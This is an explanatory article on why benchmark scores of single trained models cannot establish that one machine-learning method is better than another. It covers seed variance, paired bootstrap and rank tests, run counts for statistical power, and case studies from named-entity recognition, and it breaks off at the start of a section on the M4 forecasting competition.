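# What comparing trained models can and cannot show about the methods that produced them

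## From a model's score to a claim about a method

Machine learning builds computer programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. Researchers usually support a new machine learning method with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. They train a program with the new method and compare its score with that of a program from an existing method, the baseline. They take a higher score as evidence that the new method is better, but each score belongs to one trained program, and the same method can produce programs of quite different quality.

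### Methods, models, components and pipelines

Baking roughly illustrates the vocabulary. A baker's method is the recipe plus the baker's habits, such as how long they knead and how they adjust the oven after a bad batch. One loaf is a model. The yeast is a component, since the baker can swap it without changing the rest. The pipeline is everything done before a judge tastes the loaf, including slicing it. A judge who tastes one loaf from each baker learns which loaf is better but can't tell which recipe is better, because the same recipe gives a flat loaf on some days.

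In machine learning, the method is the whole procedure that turns data into a model. It includes the preparation and handling of the data, the architecture (the layout of the network), the loss function (the quantity that training minimizes), the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the network's weights), the rule for tuning, and any final step that combines the outputs of several models (ensembling). A model is the set of trained weights that one run produces. *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2018) makes the same distinction but calls the method a "learning approach".

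Researchers usually split their data into three sets. They fit the weights on the training set, use the development set to choose among candidate models, and hold back the test set for the final score. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). A team's tuning budget is the number of settings it tries, or the compute it spends trying them. A seed is the number that starts the random generator, which determines the initial weights, the order of the training examples and other random choices. Running the same code on the same data with a new seed gives a different model.

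In a shared task, organizers give many teams the same data and rank the submitted systems by one score. A leaderboard is an ongoing ranking of the same kind. Both rank individual entries, but people often read them as rankings of methods. Reimers and Gurevych quote two examples. The organizers of a 2017 contest on sentence similarity called the winning model "the best overall system", and a 2015 paper called the winner of an image-recognition contest the "year's best approach".

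### Dietterich's nine questions

*Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) is the usual reference for the distinction between a classifier, which assigns an example to a class, and a learning algorithm, which constructs a classifier from labelled examples. For example, a company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells puts the same finished classifier into every machine, so it wants the best classifier. A company that sells a mail program that keeps learning from the junk each user flags is shipping a learning algorithm. Every customer will end up with a different filter, so the company has to care about the filters the algorithm tends to produce.

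Dietterich arranged the statistical questions of machine learning as a tree. It branches by whether the researcher is studying one domain or several, studying classifiers or algorithms, estimating the accuracy of one or choosing between two, and working with a large sample or a small one. The single-domain branches give eight questions. Dietterich thought the ninth, which of two algorithms does better on new domains, was perhaps the most fundamental and difficult. The paper is about Question 8: given two algorithms and a small data set, which algorithm will produce more accurate classifiers from training sets of that size?

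Four sources of variation can mislead anyone who tries to answer it:

- the choice of test items
- the choice of training examples
- randomness inside the algorithm, such as random starting weights
- wrong labels in the test data

A researcher can allow for unlucky test items and wrong labels by considering the size of the test set. But to allow for the effects of the training examples and the learning algorithm's internal randomness, the researcher has to run it several times and measure how much the resulting classifiers vary.

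McNemar's test, one of those Dietterich examined, needs only one run of each algorithm. It uses the items that exactly one of the two classifiers gets right. If the classifiers are equally accurate, those items should split between them like tosses of a fair coin. Dietterich warned that the test misses variation from training data and internal randomness, and so suits only cases where both sources of variation are small. The test never exceeded its target rate of false alarms in the paper's experiments, but those used a decision-tree program and a nearest-neighbour rule, neither of which starts from random weights. Reimers and Gurevych studied neural networks, which do start from random weights, and found that single comparisons between two copies of the same network method produce false alarms far more often than the nominal 5%.

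### Four claims of rising strength

A pair of benchmark scores can stand behind any of four claims:

1. The score claim: this model scored higher on these items.
2. The model claim: this model would also score higher on new items of the same kind.
3. The method claim: the method behind this model yields better models on average.
4. The component claim: one named component of that method causes the gain.

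If a program always gives the same answer to the same question, counting its correct answers in one run is enough to establish its score on a test. A language model's output is partly random, so its score can change between runs of the same test, and the tester has to average several runs.

A claim about a model, rather than its score on one benchmark, must account for the choice of questions. NIST's *New Report* (2026), which introduces the US standards institute's guide to the statistics of AI evaluation, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", measured on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy" across the wider universe of similar questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For those pairs, the results support a claim about the scores but leave open whether the models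 themselves differ in accuracy on such questions.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52. Each model always gives the same answer to the same question. With another 100 questions from the same source, A's count would typically change by about five, which is the standard deviation √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5). B's lead of two is well within that variation, so it could be due to which questions were drawn.

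### What a bootstrap over test items measures

A significance test puts a number on this kind of doubt. Its p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two models were in fact equally good. In language processing a common choice is the paired bootstrap of Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein (2012), in *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP*. *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025) restates the procedure, which runs as follows:

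1. Draw items at random from the test set, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new set is as large as the old. Some items will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Score both models on the new set and note the difference.
3. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of resampled sets on which the difference is more than twice the original one.

The factor of two is needed because the resampled differences cluster around the observed difference, whereas differences between two equally good models would cluster around zero. Subtracting the observed difference from each resampled difference centers them on zero. A resampled difference more than twice the observed one therefore corresponds to a chance gap larger than the one observed.

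The procedure is paired because each resample uses the same items for both models, which cancels much of the variation in item difficulty. Wang calculates the benefit for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half the problems, an unpaired test needs a gap of 11 percentage points to reach the usual 5% significance threshold. Pairing lowers that to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

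None of this tests the claim about the methods, because resampling changes only the test items and keeps the same two sets of weights. As Reimers and Gurevych put it, the null hypothesis is that the two *models* would perform equally on the complete data distribution. Rejecting it supports a conclusion about those two models, but a second run of either method would have produced a different model.

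Clark, Dyer and colleagues (2011), in *Better Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Machine Translation*, measured how much variation between training runs can matter. They ran the optimizer 50 times each for a German–English translation system and a variant that first segmented the German words. The variant averaged slightly higher, at 18.7 against 18.5 on BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations. They then compared single pairs of runs using a close relative of the bootstrap that swaps translated sentences between the two systems. Comparing a high-scoring baseline run with a low-scoring run of the variant gave p = 0.95, while comparing a low-scoring baseline run with a high-scoring run of the variant gave p = 0.003. Both comparisons used the same methods and test sentences, so a team that ran each system once could have honestly reported either p-value.

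### A score as a sum of parts

It helps to write out what goes into one published score when the training set is fixed:

score = expected score of the method + deviation due to tuning + deviation due to the seed + evaluation noise

The expected score is the average over all the models the method could have produced under its tuning rule. The tuning term is the gain or loss from the hyperparameters this search happened to find. The seed term is the further gain or loss from this run's random choices, and its spread across runs is training noise. Evaluation noise is the gap between the model's measured score and its true performance, which comes from the finite set of items and from random sampling of answers. The sum holds by definition, since each term is what remains after the earlier ones. It combines two pieces of formal work. Reimers and Gurevych write a test score as true performance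 plus noise from the finite test set. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, model a pipeline as a hyperparameter search followed by training, each with its own random choices.

Subtract one score from another and the difference has the same four parts. Only the difference in expected scores is the method effect. Here is an invented case with a test set of 10,000 items, in which method A is better than method B by one point:

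| Part of the score | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score of the method | 80.0 | 79.0 |
| Deviation due to tuning | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| Deviation due to the seed | −0.9 | +0.8 |
| Evaluation noise | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Published score | 78.4 | 80.3 |

B's model scores 1.9 points higher than A's. With 10,000 test items, this difference would very probably be significant in a bootstrap test. That result would be correct, because B's model is better than A's; without evaluation noise, the scores would be 80.1 for B and 78.7 for A. But the claim that B is the better method is still false, and a larger test set would only strengthen the evidence that B's model is better.

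The worse method can produce the better model without an unusual run. Suppose A's mean score is one point higher than B's, and tuning and seed together scatter each method's models around its mean in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. Then B's model beats A's in about 24% of single comparisons. If each team instead averages ten models, each with its own tuning search and seed, B's average is higher about 1% of the time.

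Bouthillier and colleagues measured how much variance each source causes in practice on five tasks, from image classification to predicting which peptides bind to an immune protein. They varied one source at a time, with 200 seeds for each source in training and 20 repeats of each hyperparameter search. Resampling the data caused the most variance. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much, and the hyperparameter search caused about as much as the initial weights. The sources interact, so their variances do not add up to the total. That total was of the same order as the improvements that successive papers had published on these benchmarks, which makes the invented case above more plausible.

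### Evidence for a method and for a component

The method claim therefore needs repeated training. A common design uses matched seeds: the researcher trains both methods with the same list of seeds and compares them pair by pair. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) records the difference for each seed and then bootstraps those differences. The arithmetic is the same as before, but the things resampled are now training runs, and so the conclusion is about methods. Pairing helps when the two scores rise and fall together, because

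Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

and a positive covariance shrinks the noise in the difference. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) applies a paired t-test to 50 seeds for the same purpose, with both algorithms trained and evaluated on identical data splits for each seed. Fewer runs can do if the effect is large. Reimers and Gurevych put the minimum at six pairs for a common rank-based test at the 5% level.

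A "better" method can reasonably mean one with a higher expected score or one more likely to win any single comparison. A method that usually does well but occasionally fails badly can be more likely to win and still have the lower expected score. A paper should state which meaning it uses.

Running more seeds does not correct for unequal tuning. If a team tries 200 settings for its own method and copies the baseline's settings from an old paper, the difference in tuning favours the new method in every run, and averaging over seeds does not remove it. Bouthillier and colleagues would ideally repeat the whole hyperparameter search for every run, but few groups have enough compute for that. They found that a workable compromise is to vary as many of the other random choices as possible, including the data split. This came closer to the ideal estimate than varying fewer choices did, and it used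 1/51 of the compute that the ideal requires.

A claim about one component needs further evidence, because new methods tend to arrive as packages. Suppose a team introduces a new optimizer and, in the same paper, cleans the training data and trains for longer. A comparison over fifty matched seeds may show beyond doubt that the package performs better, but not whether the optimizer contributed. The cleaner data and longer training are confounds, meaning other differences between the two systems that could explain the gain by themselves. Testing the optimizer's contribution takes an ablation, an experiment that removes or swaps one component and keeps the rest the same. A learning rate that suited the old optimizer may work badly with the new one, so a fair swap often includes fresh tuning on both sides. Components can also depend on one another. If the optimizer helps only on the cleaned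 data, it has no single effect to report, and the paper should attribute the gain to the combination.

### Stating the question first

Like Dietterich, *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models* (Williams, 2026) starts by distinguishing kinds of comparison. Its checklist first asks researchers to decide whether they are comparing predictors (trained models) on a single task, learning algorithms on a single task, or learning algorithms across several tasks. They then choose a loss that fits the practical use, and list which factors the experiment compares and which it should average over, before choosing a statistical test. Williams observes that benchmark contests such as ImageNet usually compare predictors, and that researchers compare learning algorithms on a single task much less often. Of five papers that Williams reviewed for a recent leading conference, one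 handled model comparison satisfactorily.

The guide sets a stricter standard than most practice by requiring averaging over random initial weights even when comparing predictors, and variation in the training set as well when comparing learning algorithms. By that standard, results from a hundred seeds on one fixed training set support a claim about the method for that training set only. Reimers and Gurevych likewise define the ideal comparison as one with fresh training, development and test data each time, but concede that for most tasks nobody can collect that data.

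When models are compared across tasks, the choice of benchmark also introduces luck. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined ten public leaderboards that average over many tasks or datasets and compared the top 20 models on each, pair by pair. Oh checked whether the higher-ranked model's lead was more than a fifth of the spread in the two models' differences across tasks, whether it won on more than 60% of the tasks, and whether it would still lead if any fifth of the tasks were removed. More than half of the pairs failed at least one check. On MMLU, a 57-subject exam for language models, failures were most frequent among the top ten, where authors most often claim the state of the art. Oh recommends that authors claim no more than their results support, which requires no new experiments.

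## Named-entity recognition: one network compared with itself

Named-entity recognition is the task of finding the names in a text and labelling each one as a person, a place, an organization or something else. Many papers use the English and German data from a 2003 shared task of the Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning (CoNLL). The usual score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a system's marked names that are right) and recall (the share of the true names that it finds). By 2016 the leading English systems scored about 91 out of 100, and a gain of a few tenths of a point could support a claim of progress.

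### Two published taggers change places

In 2016 Lample and colleagues published a system with an F1 of 90.94 on the English data. Ma and Hovy published one with 91.21 and concluded that the improvement was significant. In *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, Reimers and Gurevych (2017) reran both systems many times, changing only the seed.

| System | Published F1 | New runs | Lowest | Median | Highest | Standard deviation |
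|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21 | 86 | 89.99 | 90.64 | 91.00 | 0.24 |
| Lample and colleagues | 90.94 | 41 | 90.19 | 90.81 | 91.14 | 0.18 |

Repeated runs reversed the ranking, and the Lample system had the higher median and the smaller spread. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions, showed that equal methods would differ this much less than 1% of the time. None of the 86 new runs of the Ma and Hovy system reached its published score. The original run may have been lucky, or the setup may have differed. The best and worst of the new runs differed by a full point, which was highly statistically significant on the test sentences.

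The systems' designs differ mainly in how they represent a word's spelling. Ma and Hovy use a convolutional network that looks at three letters at a time, while Lample and colleagues use a recurrent network that reads all the letters in order. Reimers and Gurevych tested this component separately by swapping it within one program, across 217 randomly chosen configurations. Each design was best in 36.4% of them, and using no spelling component was best in the rest. The median gap between the two designs was 0.01 points. It would therefore be wrong to credit the published lead to the convolutional network, just as it would be wrong to credit it to the method as a whole.

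### Two copies of one method

In 2018 Reimers and Gurevych studied how often a single comparison misleads by comparing a method with itself. Rerunning two different systems can't show this, because nobody knows their true ranking in advance. The method was a BiLSTM-CRF, a network that processes each sentence forwards and backwards, carrying information from word to word. Its final layer, a conditional random field (CRF), picks the sequence of labels that fits together best.

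They trained this network 100,000 times on each of seven tagging tasks, with the same code and settings on the same computer, and changed only the random numbers. They then randomly labeled half of the models "method A" and the other half "method B". Since A and B are identical, a sound test of whether one method is better should show a significant difference in about 5% of cases, the false-alarm rate that the usual threshold allows.

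For single runs, they compared 50,000 pairs of models per task, using the bootstrap over test items. They also tried the more careful procedure that many papers and shared tasks follow: training several models, keeping the one with the best development score and reporting only its test score. They trained 50 models for each side, compared the best from each, and repeated this 1,000 times.

| Task | Significant, single runs | Significant, best of 50 | 95th percentile of F1 gap, single runs | 95th percentile of F1 gap, best of 50 | Correlation of development and test scores |
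|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities, ACE 2005 | 29.0% | 24.9% | 1.21 | 1.04 | 0.15 |
| Events, ACE 2005 | 34.5% | 29.1% | 4.32 | 3.73 | 0.24 |
| Phrases, CoNLL 2000 | 18.4% | 15.8% | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| English names, CoNLL 2003 | 31.0% | 21.7% | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| German names, CoNLL 2003 | 33.2% | 25.7% | 1.61 | 1.44 | 0.42 |
| German names, GermEval 2014 | 26.8% | 16.7% | 1.12 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
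| Events, TempEval 3 | 10.7% | 9.4% | 1.48 | 1.41 | −0.02 |

Two single runs of the same method differed significantly in 10.7% to 34.5% of cases. On the English named-entity task, a gap of about 0.42 points was typically statistically significant, but one pair of runs in twenty differed by more than 0.83 points, and the most extreme pair differed by 1.69. On the ACE event task, two runs of the same method once differed by 9 points.

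### Why choosing the best run does not help much

Comparing the best of 50 runs reduced the false-alarm rate only to between 9.4% and 29.1%. This is more surprising, because discarding the weak runs ought to leave each method's real potential. On the English names, the rate fell as the number of runs per side grew to about 40 or 50, then levelled off, and it was still 21.1% with 100.

Reimers and Gurevych explain this by splitting both scores into true performance and evaluation noise, here called error:

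development score = true performance + development error

test score = true performance + test error

A team that picks the model with the highest development score is selecting partly for quality and partly for measurement error that raised the score, and that error won't recur on the test set.

In their example, method A has produced two models. The first has a true performance of 80% and a development error of −2 points, and the second has a true performance of 76% and a development error of +2 points. Both score 78% on the development set, so the team has no basis for preferring either. On the test set, the errors are +1 and −1 points, so the models score 81% and 75%. A rival method's chosen model scores 79%, so method A appears to win if the team happens to submit the first model and lose if it submits the second.

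For two models with equal development scores, subtracting the equations gives

difference in test scores = difference in development errors, with the sign reversed + difference in test errors

In the example, that is 4 + 2 = 6 points. A significance test on the test set accounts only for test errors, not for the development errors that had already determined which model the team submitted.

The development score was a weak guide to the test score. The rank correlations between the two, given in the table, run from about zero to 0.42. On the English names, the two selected models usually scored almost the same on the development set, where the 95th percentile of their gap was 0.27 points, but on the test set it was 0.67. In the 2017 experiments, the run of the Lample system with the best development score (94.44) got 90.31 on the test set. The run with the second-best development score (94.28)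 got 91.00, enough to count as state of the art at the time.

The same argument applies to deterministic methods. Two slightly different settings of the same program can score equally on the development set but differently on the test set. Reimers and Gurevych recommend a development set about as large as the test set, but many teams keep theirs small to save data for training.

### Two definitions of a better method

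If a single model can't represent its method, the comparison has to use the distribution of scores. Reimers and Gurevych formally define the two meanings of "better" for methods A and B. Under the first, A is better if its expected test score is higher. Under the second, A is better if a model from A has a more than even chance of scoring at least as well as a model from B. The definitions disagree if, for example, A scores 91 in nine runs out of ten and 70 in the tenth, while B always scores 90. A wins 90% of single comparisons, but its average is 88.9. Someone who can check a model and retrain it may prefer A, while someone who gets one attempt may prefer B.

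Welch's t-test is the usual tool for comparing expected scores. It divides the difference between the two averages by the standard error of that difference, estimated from the spread of each group. The groups can have different spreads, but the test assumes that scores roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

Two rank-based tests avoid that assumption and suit the definition based on the probability of winning. The Mann-Whitney test, for unpaired runs, in effect compares every run of A with every run of B and counts the wins. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, for matched pairs, ranks the differences by size and checks whether the large ones tend to favour the same method.

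The Wilcoxon test needs at least six pairs to reach significance at the 5% level. With five pairs, the most lopsided result is the same method winning all five, which would happen in 2 of 32 cases (6.3%) if the two methods were equal. With six pairs, this falls to 2 of 64 (3.1%). The 1% level requires at least eight pairs.

Reimers and Gurevych then repeated their experiment with 25 models on each side. Welch's test indicated a difference between the identical methods in 4.6% to 5.2% of cases, depending on the task, and the Wilcoxon test in 4.7% to 5.0%, which is the false-alarm rate the tests are designed to have. Reimers and Gurevych advise organizers of shared tasks to collect several models from each team, trained with different seeds, and to publish the mean and standard deviation.

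### How many runs a comparison needs

A test with a correct false-alarm rate can still miss a real improvement. The gaps in the table are enough to work out how many runs it needs to detect one.

Suppose the scores from one method follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The difference between two independent runs is then also normal, with mean zero and standard deviation √2 × σ. Since 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean, the 95th percentile of the gap, ignoring its sign, is

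1.96 × √2 × σ = 2.77σ

On the English names that percentile is 0.83 points, so σ is 0.83 / 2.77, or about 0.30. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a paper on speech models, multiplies a measured σ by the same 2.77 to find how far apart two single runs must be before their gap exceeds seed noise.

Now let each method have n runs. The difference between their averages has a standard error of σ × √(2/n), and a two-sided test at the 5% level needs an observed difference of 1.96 standard errors. For an experiment to clear that bar 80% of the time (a power of 80%), the true effect Δ must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. Setting Δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

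n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

For an effect of 0.2 points with σ at 0.30, the result is 35.3, so each method needs about 36 runs. Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs, so an effect of 0.1 points would need about 140 per method. An effect of 0.5 points would need six, and a true lead of 0.27 points, as implied by Ma and Hovy's published score, would need 20.

The calculation assumes normality, which holds up well for this network on this task. If σ is 0.30, about 32% of pairs should differ by more than 0.42 points, the typical threshold for significance, and 31% of pairs were significant. The largest of 50,000 gaps should be about 1.8 points, and it was 1.69. The 95th-percentile gap between averages of ten runs should be 0.83 / √10 = 0.26 points, which is what Reimers and Gurevych measured.

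The assumption of normality doesn't hold everywhere. If scores are normally distributed, the 95th percentile of the gap between two runs is about 2.9 times the median gap. The 2017 study ran hundreds of configurations twice each, and the ratio was close to 2.9 on four of its five tasks. On part-of-speech tagging it was 4.6, which suggests that runs occasionally go badly wrong or that some configurations are much noisier than others. When runs sometimes go badly wrong, the formula is only a rough guide and a rank-based test is safer.

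The value of σ also depends on the method and dataset. On the same English data, σ is 0.24 for the Ma and Hovy system and 0.18 for the Lample system, so detecting a 0.2-point difference would take 23 and 13 runs, respectively. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, applies the same formula to a case where seeds move scores by 5 points. Detecting a 5-point gain then takes 16 runs per method, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 99. The guide warns against using the spread across test questions as σ, because that spread doesn't measure variation between seeds.

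A few training runs are sometimes enough to distinguish architectures. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026) compares language-model architectures by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Over four matched seeds, the standard deviation was at most 0.08, while the main differences ranged from 0.40 to 1.05, and every difference had the same sign at every seed. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) reports p-values below 0.005 from Welch's test with three runs per architecture. Both studies repeated training only at their smallest model size because of the cost, so their evidence on noise in larger models is indirect. Many comparisons of large models lack even indirect evidence, and *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) describes repeated seeds as uncommon at that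 scale.

### When the user wants the best model

A serious objection to this averaging is that people who use a tagger will run one model and want the best one available, so they have no reason to care about the mediocre models that the same method could have produced.

Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, argues that researchers should treat the seed as a hyperparameter and tune it as they tune the learning rate. On this view, comparing two methods over random seeds means comparing many badly tuned models. Bethard lists this among the "risky" uses of seeds and cites Reimers and Gurevych (2017) as an example. Of 85 language-processing papers Bethard reviewed, 24 compared methods by varying only the seed, and another 24 used one fixed seed. To compare the best model from each method, Bethard recommends tuning the seed for both methods and then using a bootstrap over the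 test set.

That is the right test for someone who will download the finished weights, like the maker of blood-cell instruments in Dietterich's example. But the same best-of-50 procedure gave 21.7% false alarms on the English names when used to compare methods. A user who retrains the tagger on company emails will get a new model from the same method, without the luck that helped the published model win.

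A lucky seed is useful only to the extent that its advantage carries over to new data. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.15 points across runs, but Jordan estimated that the standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.033 points. In that setting, searching for a good seed mostly finds models that happen to suit the test images.

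By contrast, when BERT-large, a large language model of the time, was fine-tuned to recognize paraphrases, its true accuracy varied between runs by about 2 points. Picking a good run on validation data therefore produced a better model. The true accuracy of the smaller BERT-base varied by 0.2 points, so picking a run achieved little. Jordan also found that true accuracy varied more when the test images differed in kind from the training images, such as sketches instead of photographs.

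Selection improves the English tagger's score only slightly. The best of 50 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so a team that could see true test scores would gain about 0.67 points. The correlation between development and test scores is 0.23, so choosing by development score should gain roughly 0.16.

A team can still define its method as "train 50 models and keep the best on the development set". That is a legitimate method with its own expected score, and for many users it is the relevant one. To compare two such methods, the team has to repeat the whole procedure, including the selection. The 95th-percentile gap of 0.67 between best-of-50 models implies a standard deviation of about 0.24, so detecting a 0.2-point effect would take 23 repetitions, or 1,150 training runs, for each method.

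*Show Your Work* (2019) proposes a summary that takes less compute, the expected best validation score for a given tuning budget. If F(v) is the share of all trials scoring at most v, then the best of n random trials is at most v with probability F(v)ⁿ, and the expected best score follows from that. Plotting it against n shows whether one method leads only with a large budget. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the original estimator is biased and tends to come out too low, and derived an unbiased one. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) found that the unbiased estimator led to the wrong choice of model more often because its estimates were noisier, and recommended a biased one. None of these estimators corrects for validation scores that predict test scores poorly.

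### What a fixed data split leaves out

Bethard's second complaint applies even to people who do want to compare methods. Runs that differ only in their seed cover a narrow part of what a method can produce, because the hyperparameters never change. The 100,000 taggers also shared one training set, one development set and one test set per task. The 36 runs calculated above would therefore establish an effect only for those hyperparameters and that data split.

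Bouthillier and colleagues measured the variance from resampling and tuning, and their results suggest that this restriction matters. On their three classification tasks, most of the variation from resampling was about what the size of the test set would predict. An accuracy near 66% on 277 test items has a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points from the choice of items alone, while an accuracy near 91% on 10,000 items has a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

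More seeds cannot average this away. Suppose a single score has variance V and every run shares some fixed choices, such as the data split and the tuned settings. The runs are then correlated, and if ρ is their correlation, the average of k runs has variance

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρ × V

The first term shrinks as k grows, but the second approaches ρV. When Bouthillier and colleagues varied only the initial weights, precision levelled off at that of two fully independent repetitions, even on the task where this worked best. Part of the shared error cancels when both methods use the same split, leaving the extent to which the split happens to suit one method more than the other.

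They also simulated how often different decision rules go wrong. Comparing one run of each method gave about 10% false alarms and missed about 75% of the improvements large enough to matter. Averaging 50 runs and requiring a gain as large as a typical published one gave few false alarms but missed about 90% of those improvements. They recommend estimating the probability that A beats B in a single comparison, which Reimers and Gurevych use in their definition by chance of winning. The recommended criterion is stricter than that definition, since the data must rule out a probability of 50% and remain compatible with one of at least 75%. It gave about 5% false alarms and missed about 30% of the improvements. If seeds were the only source of variation, a 75% chance of winning on the English names would correspond to a gain of about 0.29 F1 points.

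Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, use a different tool, the linear mixed-effects model. In its simplest form it describes each score on each test item as

score = baseline average + effect of the new method + difficulty of this item + remainder

The model treats the method effect as one fixed number and item difficulties as random draws from a wider population. To test the method effect, the researcher fits the model with and without it and compares how well each version explains the data. The analysis includes every run, whatever its seed or settings. The researcher can add terms to split the variance among seeds, hyperparameters and items, or to test whether the new method helps only on certain inputs.

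Their main example is R3F, a fine-tuning method for text summarization with a published lead of 0.22 points on ROUGE-1, a score for word overlap with human summaries. In new runs, the best R3F model again scored higher than the best baseline model, 44.72 to 44.15. But when they included all 30 combinations of R3F's suggested settings and five seeds, R3F's average dropped to 41.06 and the baseline scored higher. The strength of one penalty term accounted for 8% to 28% of the variance in scores, depending on the version of ROUGE, while seeds accounted for under 1%. The share for seeds is small partly because summaries differ so much in difficulty, but on ROUGE-1 it still corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, five times the published gain.

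The reversal counts against R3F's stated aim of making fine-tuning less sensitive to its settings, but it does not prove that R3F is worse when properly tuned. A competent team would notice on development data that the strongest penalty works badly and drop it, and the baseline runs varied only in their seed. Hagmann and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no agreed rule for which range of settings belongs to a method, and in this comparison the winner depends on the range chosen.

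A component's advantage can also hold up in a test this broad. In the 2017 study, Reimers and Gurevych compared taggers with a CRF as the final layer against taggers with a simpler layer that labels each word separately. The CRF did better in 90.5% of 232 random configurations for English names, with a median gain of 0.66 points. It did worse on event detection, where neighbouring labels hardly depend on each other. The evidence therefore supports the claim that a CRF helps recognise names over a wide range of settings, but only on one split.

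### Seed studies from 2025 and 2026

The problem persists in newer networks. Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, trained nine kinds of model with 100 seeds each on up to three tasks: judging sentiment, detecting fake news and answering yes-or-no questions. Scores for older statistical methods, such as logistic regression, hardly varied between seeds. For transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, the standard deviation of F1, which ranges from 0 to 1, exceeded 0.075 in 9 of 11 cases. Bootstrapping the test set gave a standard deviation of about 0.015 or less. Papers on these tasks had claimed that one transformer beat another based on differences between 0.008 and 0.017.

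With a standard deviation of 0.075, detecting a difference of 0.02 would take about 220 runs per method. But some of this instability may come from the experiment, because Yuan and Zobel did not tune each model separately. They reject this objection, arguing that a seed chosen on validation data may not perform as well in practical use. That argument applies better to seeds than to learning rates, and a well-chosen learning rate might have prevented some of the failed runs. The study is strong evidence about transformers trained with standard settings, but weaker evidence about carefully tuned ones.

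*MGhana-ST* (Acquaye, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compares training one speech-translation model on four Ghanaian language varieties with training a separate model for each. To its credit, the paper also reports an unsuccessful first attempt, which few papers do. The table shows the change in BLEU from joint training.

| Language variety | One seed | Mean of three seeds | Standard deviation, separate models | Standard deviation, joint model |
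|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ga | +2.95 | +0.51 | 1.63 | 0.35 |
| Twi | +1.68 | +0.06 | 2.20 | 0.07 |
| Ewe | −4.46 | −6.99 | 0.56 | 1.15 |
| Fante | +0.46 | −5.11 | 0.79 | 1.43 |

With one seed, joint training appeared to help three languages and hurt one. With three seeds, no clear gain remained and the result for Fante had become a large loss. For Ga and Twi, the separate models were much noisier than the joint one, so the apparent benefit of joint training depended mostly on whether the separate model had an unlucky run. Three such noisy runs can't rule out a real gain of a point or two for these languages. The losses for Ewe and Fante are more than five times their standard errors and look reliable for this data split.

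Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned large language models to reason in Greek. They spent weeks building new training sets to improve accuracy before they retrained one configuration, changing only the seed. Its three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

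They estimated that the sampling error from their 1,000 test questions was 3.4 points either way and that the training noise was roughly twice as large. They acknowledge that this ratio is uncertain. The standard deviation across three runs was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Assuming the true value was 4.4, they calculated that detecting their largest single-run effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 runs per method, and detecting a 3.2-point effect would take about 40. They did not have the resources for either.

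Other measurements varied far less across the same three runs. All three models almost always reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. One accuracy result also remained credible, a difference of 6.9 points between training recipes. This is smaller than the 7.7-point range across the three seeds, but Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated it from 15 separately trained models, and a permutation test gave p = 0.0008.

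## The M4 forecasting competition: a ranking read as a verdict on machine learning

In the experiments described so far, one research team usually ran every method it compared. In a competition, a different team enters each method, and teams differ in skill, time and computing power. The M4 competition, a 2018 forecasting contest, is a well-documented example. Its organizers read the ranking as evidence against pure machine learning, but within a year a pure neural network had beaten the winner's score on the same data.

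### Series, scores and entrants

A time series is a sequence of measurements over time, such as a shop's monthly sales. Spyros Makridakis, a forecasting researcher, has run competitions on such data since 1982. The fourth, M4, ran from January to May 2018 and used 100,000 real series, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page. Most came from business, finance and economics. Entrants received the past values of each series and forecast the next ones, for example six years ahead for a yearly series or 18 months ahead for a monthly one. The organizers released the true values in July.

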